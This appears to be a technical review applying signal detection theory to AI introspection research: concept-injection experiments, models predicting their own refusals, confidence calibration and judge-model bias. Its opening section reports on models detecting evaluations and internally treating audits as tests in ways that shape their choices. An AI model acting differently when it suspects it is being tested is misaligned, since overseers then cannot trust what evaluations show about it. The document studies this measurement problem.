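The models were much better at telling simulated sessions from real ones when the simulated sessions contained opportunities for sabotage. They often pointed out that these situations were more sensitive than the real sessions, which were ordinary coding work. A model could therefore choose correctly by subject alone. A proper control would use real sessions with equally high stakes, but AI companies may have few of those to share. Choosing correctly between two transcripts also doesn't show that a model would suspect either one if it saw only that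 transcript.

### When the question itself raises suspicion

Asking a model whether a transcript is a test can make it look for signs of testing that it would otherwise ignore. Li and colleagues chose AUC partly because it would not change if the question raised the model's suspicion equally for every transcript.

That defence fails, as they acknowledge, if the question affects some transcripts more than others. The AUC can then change even though the model's unprompted ability to recognise tests has not. Suppose the evidence curves for deployment and evaluation transcripts are 1.5 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of .86. If the question adds one standard deviation of suspicion to half of the deployment transcripts, perhaps the ambiguous ones, the AUC falls to .75. If it adds half a standard deviation to only the evaluation transcripts, because they contain phrases that look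 suspicious once someone asks, the AUC rises to .92.

If the score is a count of a few binary answers, the AUC can change even when suspicion rises equally for both kinds of transcript. More transcripts of each kind reach the maximum score, where the judge's answers no longer separate them. Showing two transcripts together doesn't avoid the problem, since the model still learns from the question what to look for.

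Measuring a model's internal activations doesn't require asking it anything, but outsiders can't do this with closed models. Anthropic has done it with its own. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, and 36% of Claude Opus 5.5's, that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. These transcripts were all tests, so both figures are also hit rates. Running the same analysis on ordinary conversations would give the false-alarm rate.

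## When a model reports a change in its own activations, is it detecting it or saying yes?

A researcher who asks a model about its internal state usually has no way to check the answer. Concept injection makes a check possible. On some trials, the researcher adds a vector that represents a concept to the model's activations, then asks the model whether it notices anything. Because the researcher knows which trials included the vector, each answer can be scored as a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct rejection. But a model could say "yes" on an injected trial either because it detected the change or because the change made it more likely to say "yes" to any question.

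### How concept injection works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it has a list of numbers, its activations, for every token. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, built a vector for each of 50 words, such as "bread" and "dust". For "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words:

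v = h(bread) − average h(other words)

Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. The model had to say whether it detected a thought and, if so, what the thought was about. While it read the question and wrote its reply, the experiment replaced the activations h at one layer with

h + α × v

where α is the strength of the injection. A weak injection often has no visible effect. A very strong one makes the model ramble about the concept or produce garbled text.

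A judge model counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed to detect a thought before mentioning that concept. The order matters because a model that has just written "amphitheaters" for no reason could infer from its own words that something is wrong.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. If the 20% represents 10 of the 50 concepts, these results give a d' of 1.76 and a c of 1.70, after the usual small correction for zero false alarms. The large c means the model was strongly biased against reporting a detection.

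This d' is only a rough estimate. It may understate detection, because a hit required identifying the right concept, while any claim of detection would have counted as a false alarm. It may also overstate detection, because Lindsey picked the layer and strength that worked best.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the question. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, the answer was "yes" on 20% of trials with no injection and 42% of trials with one. These rates give a d' of 0.62 and a c of 0.51. Only two of the 50 replies on injection trials hinted at the injected concept.

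Lindsey also tested two simpler explanations for the main result. First, an injected concept might make the model more likely to talk about that concept, and claiming a detection would let it do so. So in one version Lindsey invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. Second, the injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no", and found no rise in "yes" answers.

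### The same push on every question

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, ran a similar control on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and got a different result. They injected a vector into the tokens of one sentence and asked the model whether it had detected a thought there. They compared the scores (logits) the model gave to "YES" and "NO" rather than counting its answers. With no injection, the logit for "NO" was 3.96 higher. They corrected for this preference by measuring how much each injection changed the gap. With the strongest injection at the first layer, the corrected accuracy was 97.3%.

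They then repeated the injections while asking factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The strongest first-layer injection moved the gap towards "YES" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999 and differed by about −0.01 on average. Injections at later layers moved both kinds of question slightly towards "NO". The model therefore showed no sign of detecting injections in this test, and the 97.3% came from a shift that did not depend on the question.

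The corrected figure also doesn't show how the model would have answered. A shift of 3.19 from a starting point of −3.96 leaves "NO" ahead by 0.77, so on average the model would still have denied detecting anything.

Lindsey's control could have missed a push like this one because it counted "yes" answers. Suppose an injection adds 3.2 to the logit gap between "yes" and "no" on every question. A detection question that starts with a 1% chance of "yes" rises to 20%. A factual question that starts at 0.01% rises only to 0.25%, which would probably go unnoticed in a few hundred trials. Very easy questions can hide a preference for "yes" in other tests for the same reason. Lindsey's result therefore rules out a push large enough to flip easy answers, but not a smaller one that noticeably changes answers only when the model is less certain.

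Other results from small models suggest the same thing. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test on Mistral-22B in which an injection shifted the logits by similar amounts on the detection question and on control questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, July 2026), a follow-up, again reports a correlation of 0.999. This adds little independent evidence, because it uses the same model and the same 40 combinations of layer and strength. An appendix contradicts the main text, concluding that the high correlation confirms "genuine sensitivity" to the injection. The main text is right, because if the model were detecting injections, its answers to the detection question would shift much more than its answers to the factual ones.

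### Stricter controls in larger models

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) changed the timing of the injection. They applied the vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first exchange of a conversation and removed it before asking the question, so the model could use only the traces left in its stored record of the earlier text. They also read the probability of "yes" directly, so they could measure rates well below 1% without sampling thousands of answers.

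With a plain description of the experiment, an injection barely changed the model's answer. The researchers then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how information about earlier internal states could reach later ones. The table shows the average probability of "yes" before and after this addition.

| Prompt | "Yes" with injection | "Yes" without injection | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
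| No document | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.13 | 2.81 |
| Document on introspection | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.15 | 1.33 |

The document lowered the criterion, but that alone can't explain the change. If d' had stayed at 0.13, a model that said "yes" to 39.9% of injections would also have said "yes" to about 35% of the trials without one. The actual rate was lower, so the answers separated the two cases far better with the document. The model seems to have had the information already. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues translated its middle layers into word probabilities, they found a clear difference between trials with and without an injection, which mostly disappeared in the last few layers.

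A general push towards "yes" probably doesn't explain this result. Going from 0.8% to 39.9% takes a shift of about 4.4 in the logit gap. The same shift would raise a "yes" probability of 50% to about 99%, but questions with no settled answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, moved by at most 8 percentage points.

An injection could instead make the model less sure of every answer, which would move a confident "no" and a confident "yes" towards the middle. If it shrank every gap in the same proportion as on the detection question, the probability of "yes" on a factual question with a gap of −12 would rise from almost zero to over 25%. But questions with an obvious answer moved by less than 0.2 points. These calculations are approximate because they use averages, but neither explanation comes close to fitting the results.

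"Yes" answers did rise on one group of controls, by up to 25.8 points. These were questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, the rise was larger than on the detection question. An injection may therefore have a wider effect on questions that confuse the model.

The result also depends heavily on the prompt and the model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 prompts. Balanced accuracy reached 84% when they asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient and added meaningless filler text. When a poetic document replaced the one on introspection, the model said "yes" 47% of the time without an injection and less often with one. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document on introspection lowered balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, worse than guessing.

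Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B claimed a detection on 53.9% of coherent trials with an injection, and Llama 3.1 405B on 31.7%. Neither model raised a false alarm on trials without an injection, of which Qwen had 30 and Llama 50. With the usual correction for zero counts, d' is 2.24 for Qwen and 1.86 for Llama. But a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10% could still produce no false alarms in 30 trials, and that rate would lower Qwen's d' to about 1.4.

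The control questions showed little sign of a general push towards "yes". Under injection, Qwen said "yes" less than 3% of the time on 17 of the 20. Of the three exceptions, two were questions it also answered "yes" to without injection, and the third was whether it had a special interest in fruits. The logits also showed that injection lowered the odds of "yes" on the control questions in most layers. This answers the objection to relying on counts alone, at least for these models.

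Questions worded like the detection question gave a less reassuring result. Lederman and Mahowald still described an experiment in which half the trials were injections and half were controls, but they changed what the researcher was supposedly doing. In one version, the researcher gave the model the feeling of having hands. In another, Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The table compares Qwen's results on these questions with its 53.9% on the detection question, all for injections at layer 30.

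| Comparison | "Yes" to the comparison question | Distance from the detection question (z scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection question, no injection | 0 of 30 | 2.24 |
| Thoughts injected into a cow | 16.3% | 1.08 |
| Feeling of having hands | 29% | 0.65 |

The first distance is the ordinary d'. The other two measure how much further "yes" rises under injection on the detection question than on a similar false claim. These two are rough because the 53.9% averages five injection strengths, while the control rates come from the strongest. They still suggest that much of Qwen's apparent detection is a readiness to accept strange claims about an experiment. Some of the effect appears specific to the detection question, since no control reached that question's rate at these layers.

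Qwen also said "yes" when asked whether someone had injected a thought into a different model, about which it had no evidence. At many layers, it did so as often as when asked about itself. At some early layers, it said "yes" much more often about itself, and Lederman and Mahowald first took this as evidence that the model had direct access to its own states. They withdrew that interpretation after finding that Qwen also rarely said "yes" about itself when the prompt was as long as the one about the other model. With a short prompt about another model, "yes" was much more common, though often still less common than when Qwen was asked about itself.

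### Did suppressing refusals improve detection?

Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and this training often also teaches them to deny having thoughts or feelings. Macar and colleagues suspected that it also suppresses true reports of an injection. They found the directions in Gemma3-27B's activations that separate harmful from harmless requests and removed most of the activity along them. The model then detected 63.8% of injections, up from 10.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

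They conclude that the model has more ability to detect injections than it normally shows. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate did rise, from 10.8 to 56.5 points, but that difference depends on the criterion, which certainly fell. After suppression, d' is 1.81. Whether that is an increase depends on the true size of the original false-alarm rate, reported as "0%", as the table shows.

| Control trials behind the 0% | Corrected false-alarm rate | d' before suppression | Change in d' |
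|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50% | 1.34 | +0.47 |
| 430 | 0.12% | 1.81 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 2.05 | −0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 2.65 | −0.85 |

If the true false-alarm rate was about 0.12%, suppression moved only the threshold, but if the rate was lower, discrimination got worse. Showing with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.12% would take about 2,500 trials with no false alarms.

The table assumes that the two evidence curves are equally wide, but evidence from injected trials probably varies much more than evidence from trials without an injection. At a higher strength, the unaltered model detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. If the widths do differ this way, the ordinary d' is higher at a stricter threshold even when discrimination is the same. With an original false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the change counts as a gain in discrimination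 for any z-ROC slope below 0.87. With a rate of 0.005%, the slope would have to be below 0.65. A real gain is quite plausible, but these two pairs of rates can't establish it. Macar and colleagues could test for one by drawing an ROC curve for each version of the model from the logits of "yes" and "no", then comparing hit rates at the same false-alarm rate.

The 0% false-alarm rate also applies only to certain wordings of the prompt. Macar and colleagues labeled each question with a trial number from 1 to 10. They found that some other numbers cause false alarms, and that "Trial 30" reliably makes the model report a thought about apples. If 30 were the only number from 1 to 30 that caused false alarms, the false-alarm rate over all thirty would be 3.3%. With the same hit rate, d' would be about 0.6.

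Other experiments in the paper give clearer evidence of discrimination. The base version of Gemma, which has had no chatbot training, reported an injection on about 40% of trials with one and 42.3% of trials without one, so its d' is about 0. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability to discriminate first appeared after a training stage that used pairs of better and worse answers. It did not appear after training on good answers alone, or after training on pairs in which the "better" and "worse" labels were shuffled.

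Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector to make Gemma report injections correctly. On 100 concepts left out of training, the vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points with no false alarms. The hit rate was therefore at least 74.7%, which implies a d' of about 3 or more if the false-alarm rate was below 1%. It is less certain how much of that d' the vector added, because the original model may already have had a high d' but a strict threshold for reporting injections.

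Some of the evidence against a bias towards "yes" is weaker than it looks. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between their vectors in each direction. The model claimed a detection in both directions for 23.3% of pairs. If detection depended on a single direction that favours "yes", a vector and its opposite could not both trigger it. But a model that answers "yes" to any disturbance in its activations would also claim a detection both times.

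The researchers also traced part of the process inside the model. Some features promote "no" when nothing unusual is happening and become less active under an injection of either sign. When the researchers restored the 200 strongest of these features to their normal level, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. This shows that the injection affects the report through several steps. But many of these features are also active around negative answers to other questions, so reducing their activity might make "yes" more likely there too. Measuring the logits on similarly worded questions whose correct answer is "no" would test this.

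### Which sentence did the researcher change?

Hahami and colleagues avoided the yes/no problem with two forced-choice tests on Llama 3.1 8B. In the localisation test, they listed ten sentences, injected a vector into the tokens of one, and asked the model which sentence contained the thought. They ran each trial ten times, injecting the vector into a different sentence each time. In the strength test, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, asked which injection was stronger, and then swapped the strengths.

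| Test | Best accuracy | Guessing | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the injected sentence among ten | 88% | 10% | 2.9 |
| Pick the stronger of two injections | 83% | 50% | 1.35 |

These results come from the best layers and strengths, and the model succeeded only when the injection came early. In the strength test, accuracy averaged 47% when the injection came at layer 15 or later. Hahami and colleagues suggest that only an early injection leaves the model enough layers to turn the disturbance into an answer. They also examined the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In a simpler test with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, all 32 heads in layer 3 identified the right sentence every time.

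The follow-up tested six models from two families. When the Llama models chose among five sentences, where guessing gives 20%, the one-billion-parameter model's best accuracy was at or below chance. The best accuracy was about 65% for the three-billion-parameter model and about 88% for the eight-billion-parameter model. The Gemma models, with 2 to 26 billion parameters, reached roughly 85% to 95% on the strength test with abstract concepts.

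Training can improve localisation. Hahami and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model on examples of the task, which raised its average accuracy with ten sentences from 9.6% to 60.6%. They also report that the gain carried over to the strength test, where guessing gives 50%. Under a slightly different form of training, average accuracy on that test rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. The untrained model tended to pick the weaker injection, and the trained one did little better than chance on average, although it reached 100% at some settings.

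The follow-up goes too far in calling both tests "confound-free". They rule out a preference for "yes" or for a fixed position, but an injection could make the model more likely to choose the altered sentence whatever the question. The matching control is to inject a vector into one sentence and ask something unrelated, such as which sentence mentions an animal. If the model still tended to choose the altered sentence, at least part of its success at localisation would come from that tendency.

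A model can also find an altered sentence without knowing that the change was internal. An injection at one of the first layers resembles a change to the words, so the model may just pick the sentence that reads oddly. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by asking models to choose between thought injection, manipulation of the prompt, and no change. In one set of trials with a real injection, the answer was "thought injection" 40.2% of the time and "prompt manipulation" 37.6%. In another set the figures were 30.3% and 30.2%, and in a third, where the model mostly reported no change, 2.6% and 5.3%. A model could therefore be good at detecting a change but unable to tell whether it was in the text or in its activations.

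### Noticing a change and naming it

Correctly naming the injected concept is weaker evidence of detection than it seems. Injecting the vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread", so a model that says "yes" for any reason and then needs a word to finish the sentence will often produce the right one. A false "yes" followed by the right word looks exactly like a successful report. Lindsey's rule that the claim must come before the word excludes models that infer the injection from what they have written, but it does not exclude these false reports.

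Lederman and Mahowald found that models often detect an injection without correctly naming the injected concept. When Qwen claimed a detection and named a specific wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen's wrong guesses may partly reflect a habit, because it answers "apple" with a probability of 97% when asked just to name a word. Still, the model seems to have registered a disturbance and filled in a common, concrete noun, because if it had partial access to the content of the injection, its mistakes should usually be related to the injected concept.

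Three further experiments support that reading:

- Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the name of the concept. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. Neither model raised false alarms when the word appeared without an injection.
- They also stopped the injection just before the reply. Detection hardly changed, but for injections in the later half of the model, Qwen mentioned the concept much less often.
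- With injections at layer 35, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply and correct ones about 43 words in. The continuing injection seems to need time to pull the model away from its default guess.

Macar and colleagues found a similar split in Gemma. Detection was highest for injections in the middle layers, while naming improved towards the last layers, where the vector has a more direct effect on the next word. To measure naming alone, they started the reply with a claim of detection and let the model finish it. Restoring the features that promote "no" lowered naming from 57.7% to 46.2%, a much smaller drop than in detection. Suppressing refusals did not raise the share of detection claims that named the right concept, which was about 43% before the change and 38% after it.

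Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept's vector into a model, switched the injection off, then showed the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. This removed the most direct way for the vector to produce a correct answer, since a tendency to write "death" does not by itself favour the number next to "death". With the best prompt, and reading the answer from a layer near the end instead of the final output, they recovered "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but never "cats" or "bread". Overall, the answers carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17.

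The model therefore keeps information about which concept the researchers injected, and can use it to make a choice. This may not mean that the model recognises an injection. If "death" is still active in its stored record of the conversation, the model could pick that item because it seems familiar, without detecting that anyone put it there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and note that yes/no detection was at chance with the prompt that worked best for naming the concept.

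## How well do models predict their own refusals?

A model's prediction about its own behaviour is easier to check than a claim about its internal state, such as whether a concept has been injected, because the tester only has to see what the model does next. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Tanay Gondil asked four models whether they would refuse a request, how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 5, and how harmful the request was. Gondil then sent each model the same request in a fresh conversation, where it couldn't see its prediction. An automated classifier labelled each reply as a full refusal, a partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and the main analysis counts partial refusals as refusals.

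The 300 requests cover ten sensitive topics and five levels of harm. Each came in three wordings, which gave about 900 trials for each of three models. Llama 3.1 405B also received extra variants, bringing the total to 3,754 data points. A hit is a refusal that the model predicted, and a false alarm is a predicted refusal that didn't happen.

### The rates behind d' and c

Gondil reports d', c and accuracy for each model but not the hit and false-alarm rates. Anyone can recover them, because z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(FA) = −d'/2 − c. For Llama, with a d' of 3.29 and a c of −0.86, these give 2.505 and −0.785, which are a hit rate of 99.4% and a false-alarm rate of 21.6%. Accuracy then reveals the share of requests that the model refused, p, because

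accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − FA)

| Model | d' | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Implied share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 98.5% | 9.1% | 93.0% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 90.2% | 2.5% | 95.7% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 99.4% | 21.6% | 80.0% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 84.6% | 8.4% | 88.9% | 39% |

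The method works where the paper gives enough detail to check it. GPT-5.2 made 45 false alarms and 55 misses. These counts fit these rates if the model refused about 360 of 900 requests.

Llama has a much higher d' than GPT-5.2 but is nine points less accurate. Gondil attributes the gap to Llama's bias towards predicting refusals and its poor calibration. The recovered rates suggest another cause. Llama seems to have refused very few requests, so nearly every request was a chance for a false alarm. If it had refused 39% of requests, as GPT-5.2 did, the same hit and false-alarm rates would have given an accuracy of about 87%. With a neutral threshold, its accuracy would have been 95% at any refusal rate.

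A prompt might move such a threshold. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) had three models make simple choices between two answers and warned them that one answer carried a high risk. On a task about missing words, GPT-5's criterion was −0.03 with no warning, −1.43 with a warning about one answer and 0.77 with a warning about the other. The criteria for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 usually moved in the right direction too, but by less.

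### Llama's figures don't agree

Gondil also reports accuracy separately for requests that a model consistently answered and requests that it consistently refused. Llama's accuracy was 68.7% on the first group and 98.9% on the second. If Llama had refused only 8% of requests, its overall accuracy would be about 71%. The reported 80.0% implies that it refused roughly 40%, and rounding is far too small to explain the difference.

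The text of the paper gives a third version, that most requests fell into the consistently refused group because Llama predicts refusal so often. But Gondil defines the groups by what the model did, so Llama's predictions can't affect which group a request falls into. If most requests had been in the consistently refused group, Llama's accuracy would also have been at least 83%.

The 40% figure seems the most plausible. The most harmful requests, from the public AdvBench collection, make up about a sixth of the set, so a model that refused only 8% of all requests would have complied with at least half of the AdvBench ones. But if Llama did refuse 40%, the accuracies for the separate groups imply a d' of only about 2.2 to 2.8. GPT-5.2 has a d' of 2.40, so the contrast between a model that discriminates well but scores badly and one that does the reverse may come from an error in the analysis.

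Whether Llama's predictions are useful also depends on its refusal rate. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) compares each model with a dummy predictor based only on how often the model shows a given behavior. If Llama refused 8% of requests, a dummy that always predicted compliance would be right 92% of the time and easily beat Llama's own predictions, but at a 40% refusal rate it would be right only 60% of the time.

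GPT-5.2's result has a different weakness, which is that it holds only if partial refusals count as refusals, although Gondil says that the main findings hold under both definitions. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changed. A fall that large is possible only if at least 289 of the roughly 305 refusals that GPT-5.2 correctly predicted were partial. Under the strict definition its d' would be below zero, because it predicted refusal for at most 23% of its full refusals and at least 40% of its other replies. Its d' of 2.40 therefore measures how well it predicts replies that decline part of a request.

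### Does discrimination collapse near the boundary?

Gondil reports that d' falls by 40% to 75% on requests near the safety boundary, meaning those that a model refused between 20% and 40% of the time or between 60% and 80%. With three wordings per request, the only possible refusal rates are 0, one third, two thirds and 1, so a boundary request is one where the model refused one or two of the three wordings.

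Requests that a model refuses under some wordings but not others are hard to predict by definition. A forecaster might know the exact refusal rate of every request but be unable to tell the wordings apart. If the model refuses a request one third of the time, this forecaster does best by always predicting "comply", which is right 67% of the time. Among requests with that refusal rate, the forecaster's d' is 0 because the prediction is the same whether or not the model refuses.

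| Model | Accuracy, refused one time in three | Accuracy, refused two times in three |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who knows the rate | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55.6% | 66.7% |

Both Claude models beat the forecaster, so they seem to have been able to predict, to some extent, which wording they would refuse. The d' values that Gondil reports for boundary requests also suggest this, since they range from 0.5 to 2.1, which is lower than the overall figures but still above 0.

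The figures for clear cases do not really measure discrimination. Each model's "safe" group contains only requests it never refused, so the group has no hit rate. The usual correction for extreme rates turns zero hits out of zero refusals into a hit rate of 50%, which has a z-score of 0, so d' depends only on the false-alarm rate. GPT-5.2 predicted its behavior correctly on 96.4% of its safe requests, which gives a d' of 1.80 when calculated this way, almost exactly the 1.78 that Gondil reports. GPT-5.2's fall from 1.78 to 0.51 therefore compares a false-alarm rate in one group with discrimination in another.

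It would be fairer to group requests by the harm levels that Gondil assigned before the models replied. Sonnet 4 mispredicted 9.0% of "borderline" requests and 20.7% of "likely harmful" ones. The paper gives refusal rates of 0.3% and 57% for these levels, which are consistent with Sonnet 4's overall rate. A dummy predictor would be wrong on 0.3% of the borderline requests and 43% of the likely harmful ones. Sonnet 4 therefore had its highest error rate at the level where its predictions were most informative, and it did worse than the dummy on borderline requests.

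### Knowledge of itself or of chatbots in general?

A model could predict its own refusals well without any special knowledge of itself. Almost any chatbot will refuse to help someone build a bomb, and a model can learn that from its training text. Gondil does not control for this, but the data would allow it because all four models received the same requests. If Sonnet 4's predictions matched GPT-5.2's refusals as well as GPT-5.2's own predictions did, self-knowledge would not be needed to explain GPT-5.2's accuracy.

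Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran controls of this kind on nine tests of other behaviours, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They showed each model the exact test questions and asked how often it would behave that way under various conditions. Its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.24. The correlation was 0.28 when they asked about capable AI agents in general, and 0.35 when they used the average of other models' predictions about themselves. Asking about "you" lowered the predicted rates of harmful behaviour by 0.15, which is a response bias, but did not improve discrimination.

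Other comparisons between models are mixed. Zeng and colleagues found that a version of Qwen trained to predict behaviour predicted Llama's answers better than a similarly trained Llama did, though in another pair, each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did. *Can LLMs Introspect?* found that a simple classifier reading only the input text's embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the words) did as well as the models on the introspection tests the paper examined. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour were more useful for predicting it than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Some of that advantage may come from seeing their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write any, also had it. None of these studies settles the question for refusals, and general knowledge of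 chatbots is the simpler explanation until someone runs the control.

Predicting individual refusals is also different from estimating overall caution. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about their habits and had people rate their replies to ordinary prompts. The models' self-ratings of guardedness had a correlation of −0.14 with people's ratings of their caution, which is indistinguishable from zero. This does not contradict Gondil's results, because a model can rank requests correctly by how likely it is to refuse them and still be wrong about where its threshold lies, as Llama's many false alarms illustrate.

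### Confidence as a second detection task

Each prediction in Gondil's experiment came with a confidence rating. This creates a second detection task, like the one in the temperature experiments on small models, in which confidence should be higher for correct predictions than for incorrect ones. Psychologists call the prediction a type 1 judgement and the confidence rating a type 2 judgement. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish two properties of confidence. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration is whether the overall level of confidence matches accuracy, so that answers given with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time.

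The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make confidence informative. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence. Its ECE is 0, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. A second model is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when right and 60% when wrong. Its ECE is higher, at 0.16, even though its confidence identifies every error.

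The type 2 rates in the table are calculated from the accuracy and frequency of the predictions that Gondil's models made with the top rating of 5.

| Model | ECE | Accuracy at confidence 5 | Accuracy below 5 | Correct predictions rated 5 | Wrong predictions rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .048 | 96.4% | 87% | 68% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .017 | 98.3% | 80% | 88% | 34% |
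| GPT-5.2 | .095 | 89.8% | 83% | 88% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | .216 | 76.3% | 94% | 75% | 94% |

Gondil proposes trusting a model's confident predictions and having a person check the rest. This would work fairly well for Sonnet 4.5, where the person would check 15% of the predictions, which would include 66% of the errors. For GPT-5.2, the person would check 13% of the predictions, which would include only 20% of the errors. Llama's predictions were correct more often when its confidence was lower.

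The paper says that GPT-5.2 needs recalibration before its confidence is used in this way, but recalibration would not help because it leaves the order of the ratings unchanged. The calibration errors also depend on an arbitrary choice of how to convert ratings to percentages. All four errors fit a conversion of 5 to 100% and 4 to 80%, but the prompt asked only for a number from 1 to 5, so Sonnet 4.5's very low ECE may be partly luck.

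### What meta-d' adds

GPT-5.2's confidence might be less informative than Sonnet 4.5's simply because its d' is lower. In signal detection theory, a judgement is more likely to be correct when the evidence is far from the threshold, so an ideal observer would base its confidence on that distance. When d' is small, much of the evidence lies near the threshold, so even an ideal observer's confidence separates correct from incorrect judgements less well.

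Meta-d' takes this into account. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d' gives the M-ratio, which is 1 if the ratings reflect all the information behind the original judgement and lower if some is lost. In principle, calibration does not affect the M-ratio.

Servajean and Servajean measured M-ratios on three tasks, with at least 10,000 trials each, and found values between 0.65 and 0.90. In one comparison, the M-ratio ranked two models in the opposite order from a simpler measure, the AUC of confidence. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had an AUC of .80 when judging whether sentences were positive or negative, and Mistral-Medium-2508 had an AUC of .67 when judging whether sentences came from speech or writing. But DeepSeek also discriminated better on its task, with a d' of 3.24 against Mistral's 2.30. Relative to task performance,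 Mistral's confidence was better at separating its correct answers from its errors, with an M-ratio of 0.77 against DeepSeek's 0.69.

Predicting a refusal is a yes-or-no decision, so meta-d' suits it. It doesn't suit open-ended questions, which involve no such decision from which to calculate d'. Cacioli withdrew results for open-ended questions because the method forced the ratio of meta-d' to d' close to 1. Gondil doesn't publish the ratings in enough detail to calculate meta-d', and Sonnet 4's three misses would be too few anyway. A rough comparison is still possible with an ideal observer that has the same d', threshold and refusal rate as the model. For GPT-5.2, the ideal observer would make about 46% of its errors among its 13% least certain predictions, while GPT-5.2 made 20% of its errors there. For Sonnet 4.5, the ideal figure is about 81% and the actual figure is 66%. GPT-5.2's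 lower d' therefore explains only part of the gap between the two models.

Training can improve both the calibration of a model's confidence and how well it discriminates between right and wrong answers. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, sampled a model's answers to each question many times and trained it to report a confidence based on how often the answers agreed. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell from .75 to .04 and the AUC of its confidence rose from .53 to .76. Its accuracy across the three training subjects hardly changed, so better answers don't explain the gain. The improvement did not reliably carry over to a forced-choice task, in which the model picked which of two questions it was more likely to get right.

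## What happens when the AI judge is biased?

A free-text test can easily produce more answers than people can read. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, sorted about 20,000 replies into refusals and non-refusals. Researchers usually give this job to a judge model, a language model that labels another system's output. The judge has its own discrimination and response bias, and both affect the rates the test reports.

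Let H be the share of real refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and FA the share of non-refusals that it labels as refusals. The refusal rate it reports is then

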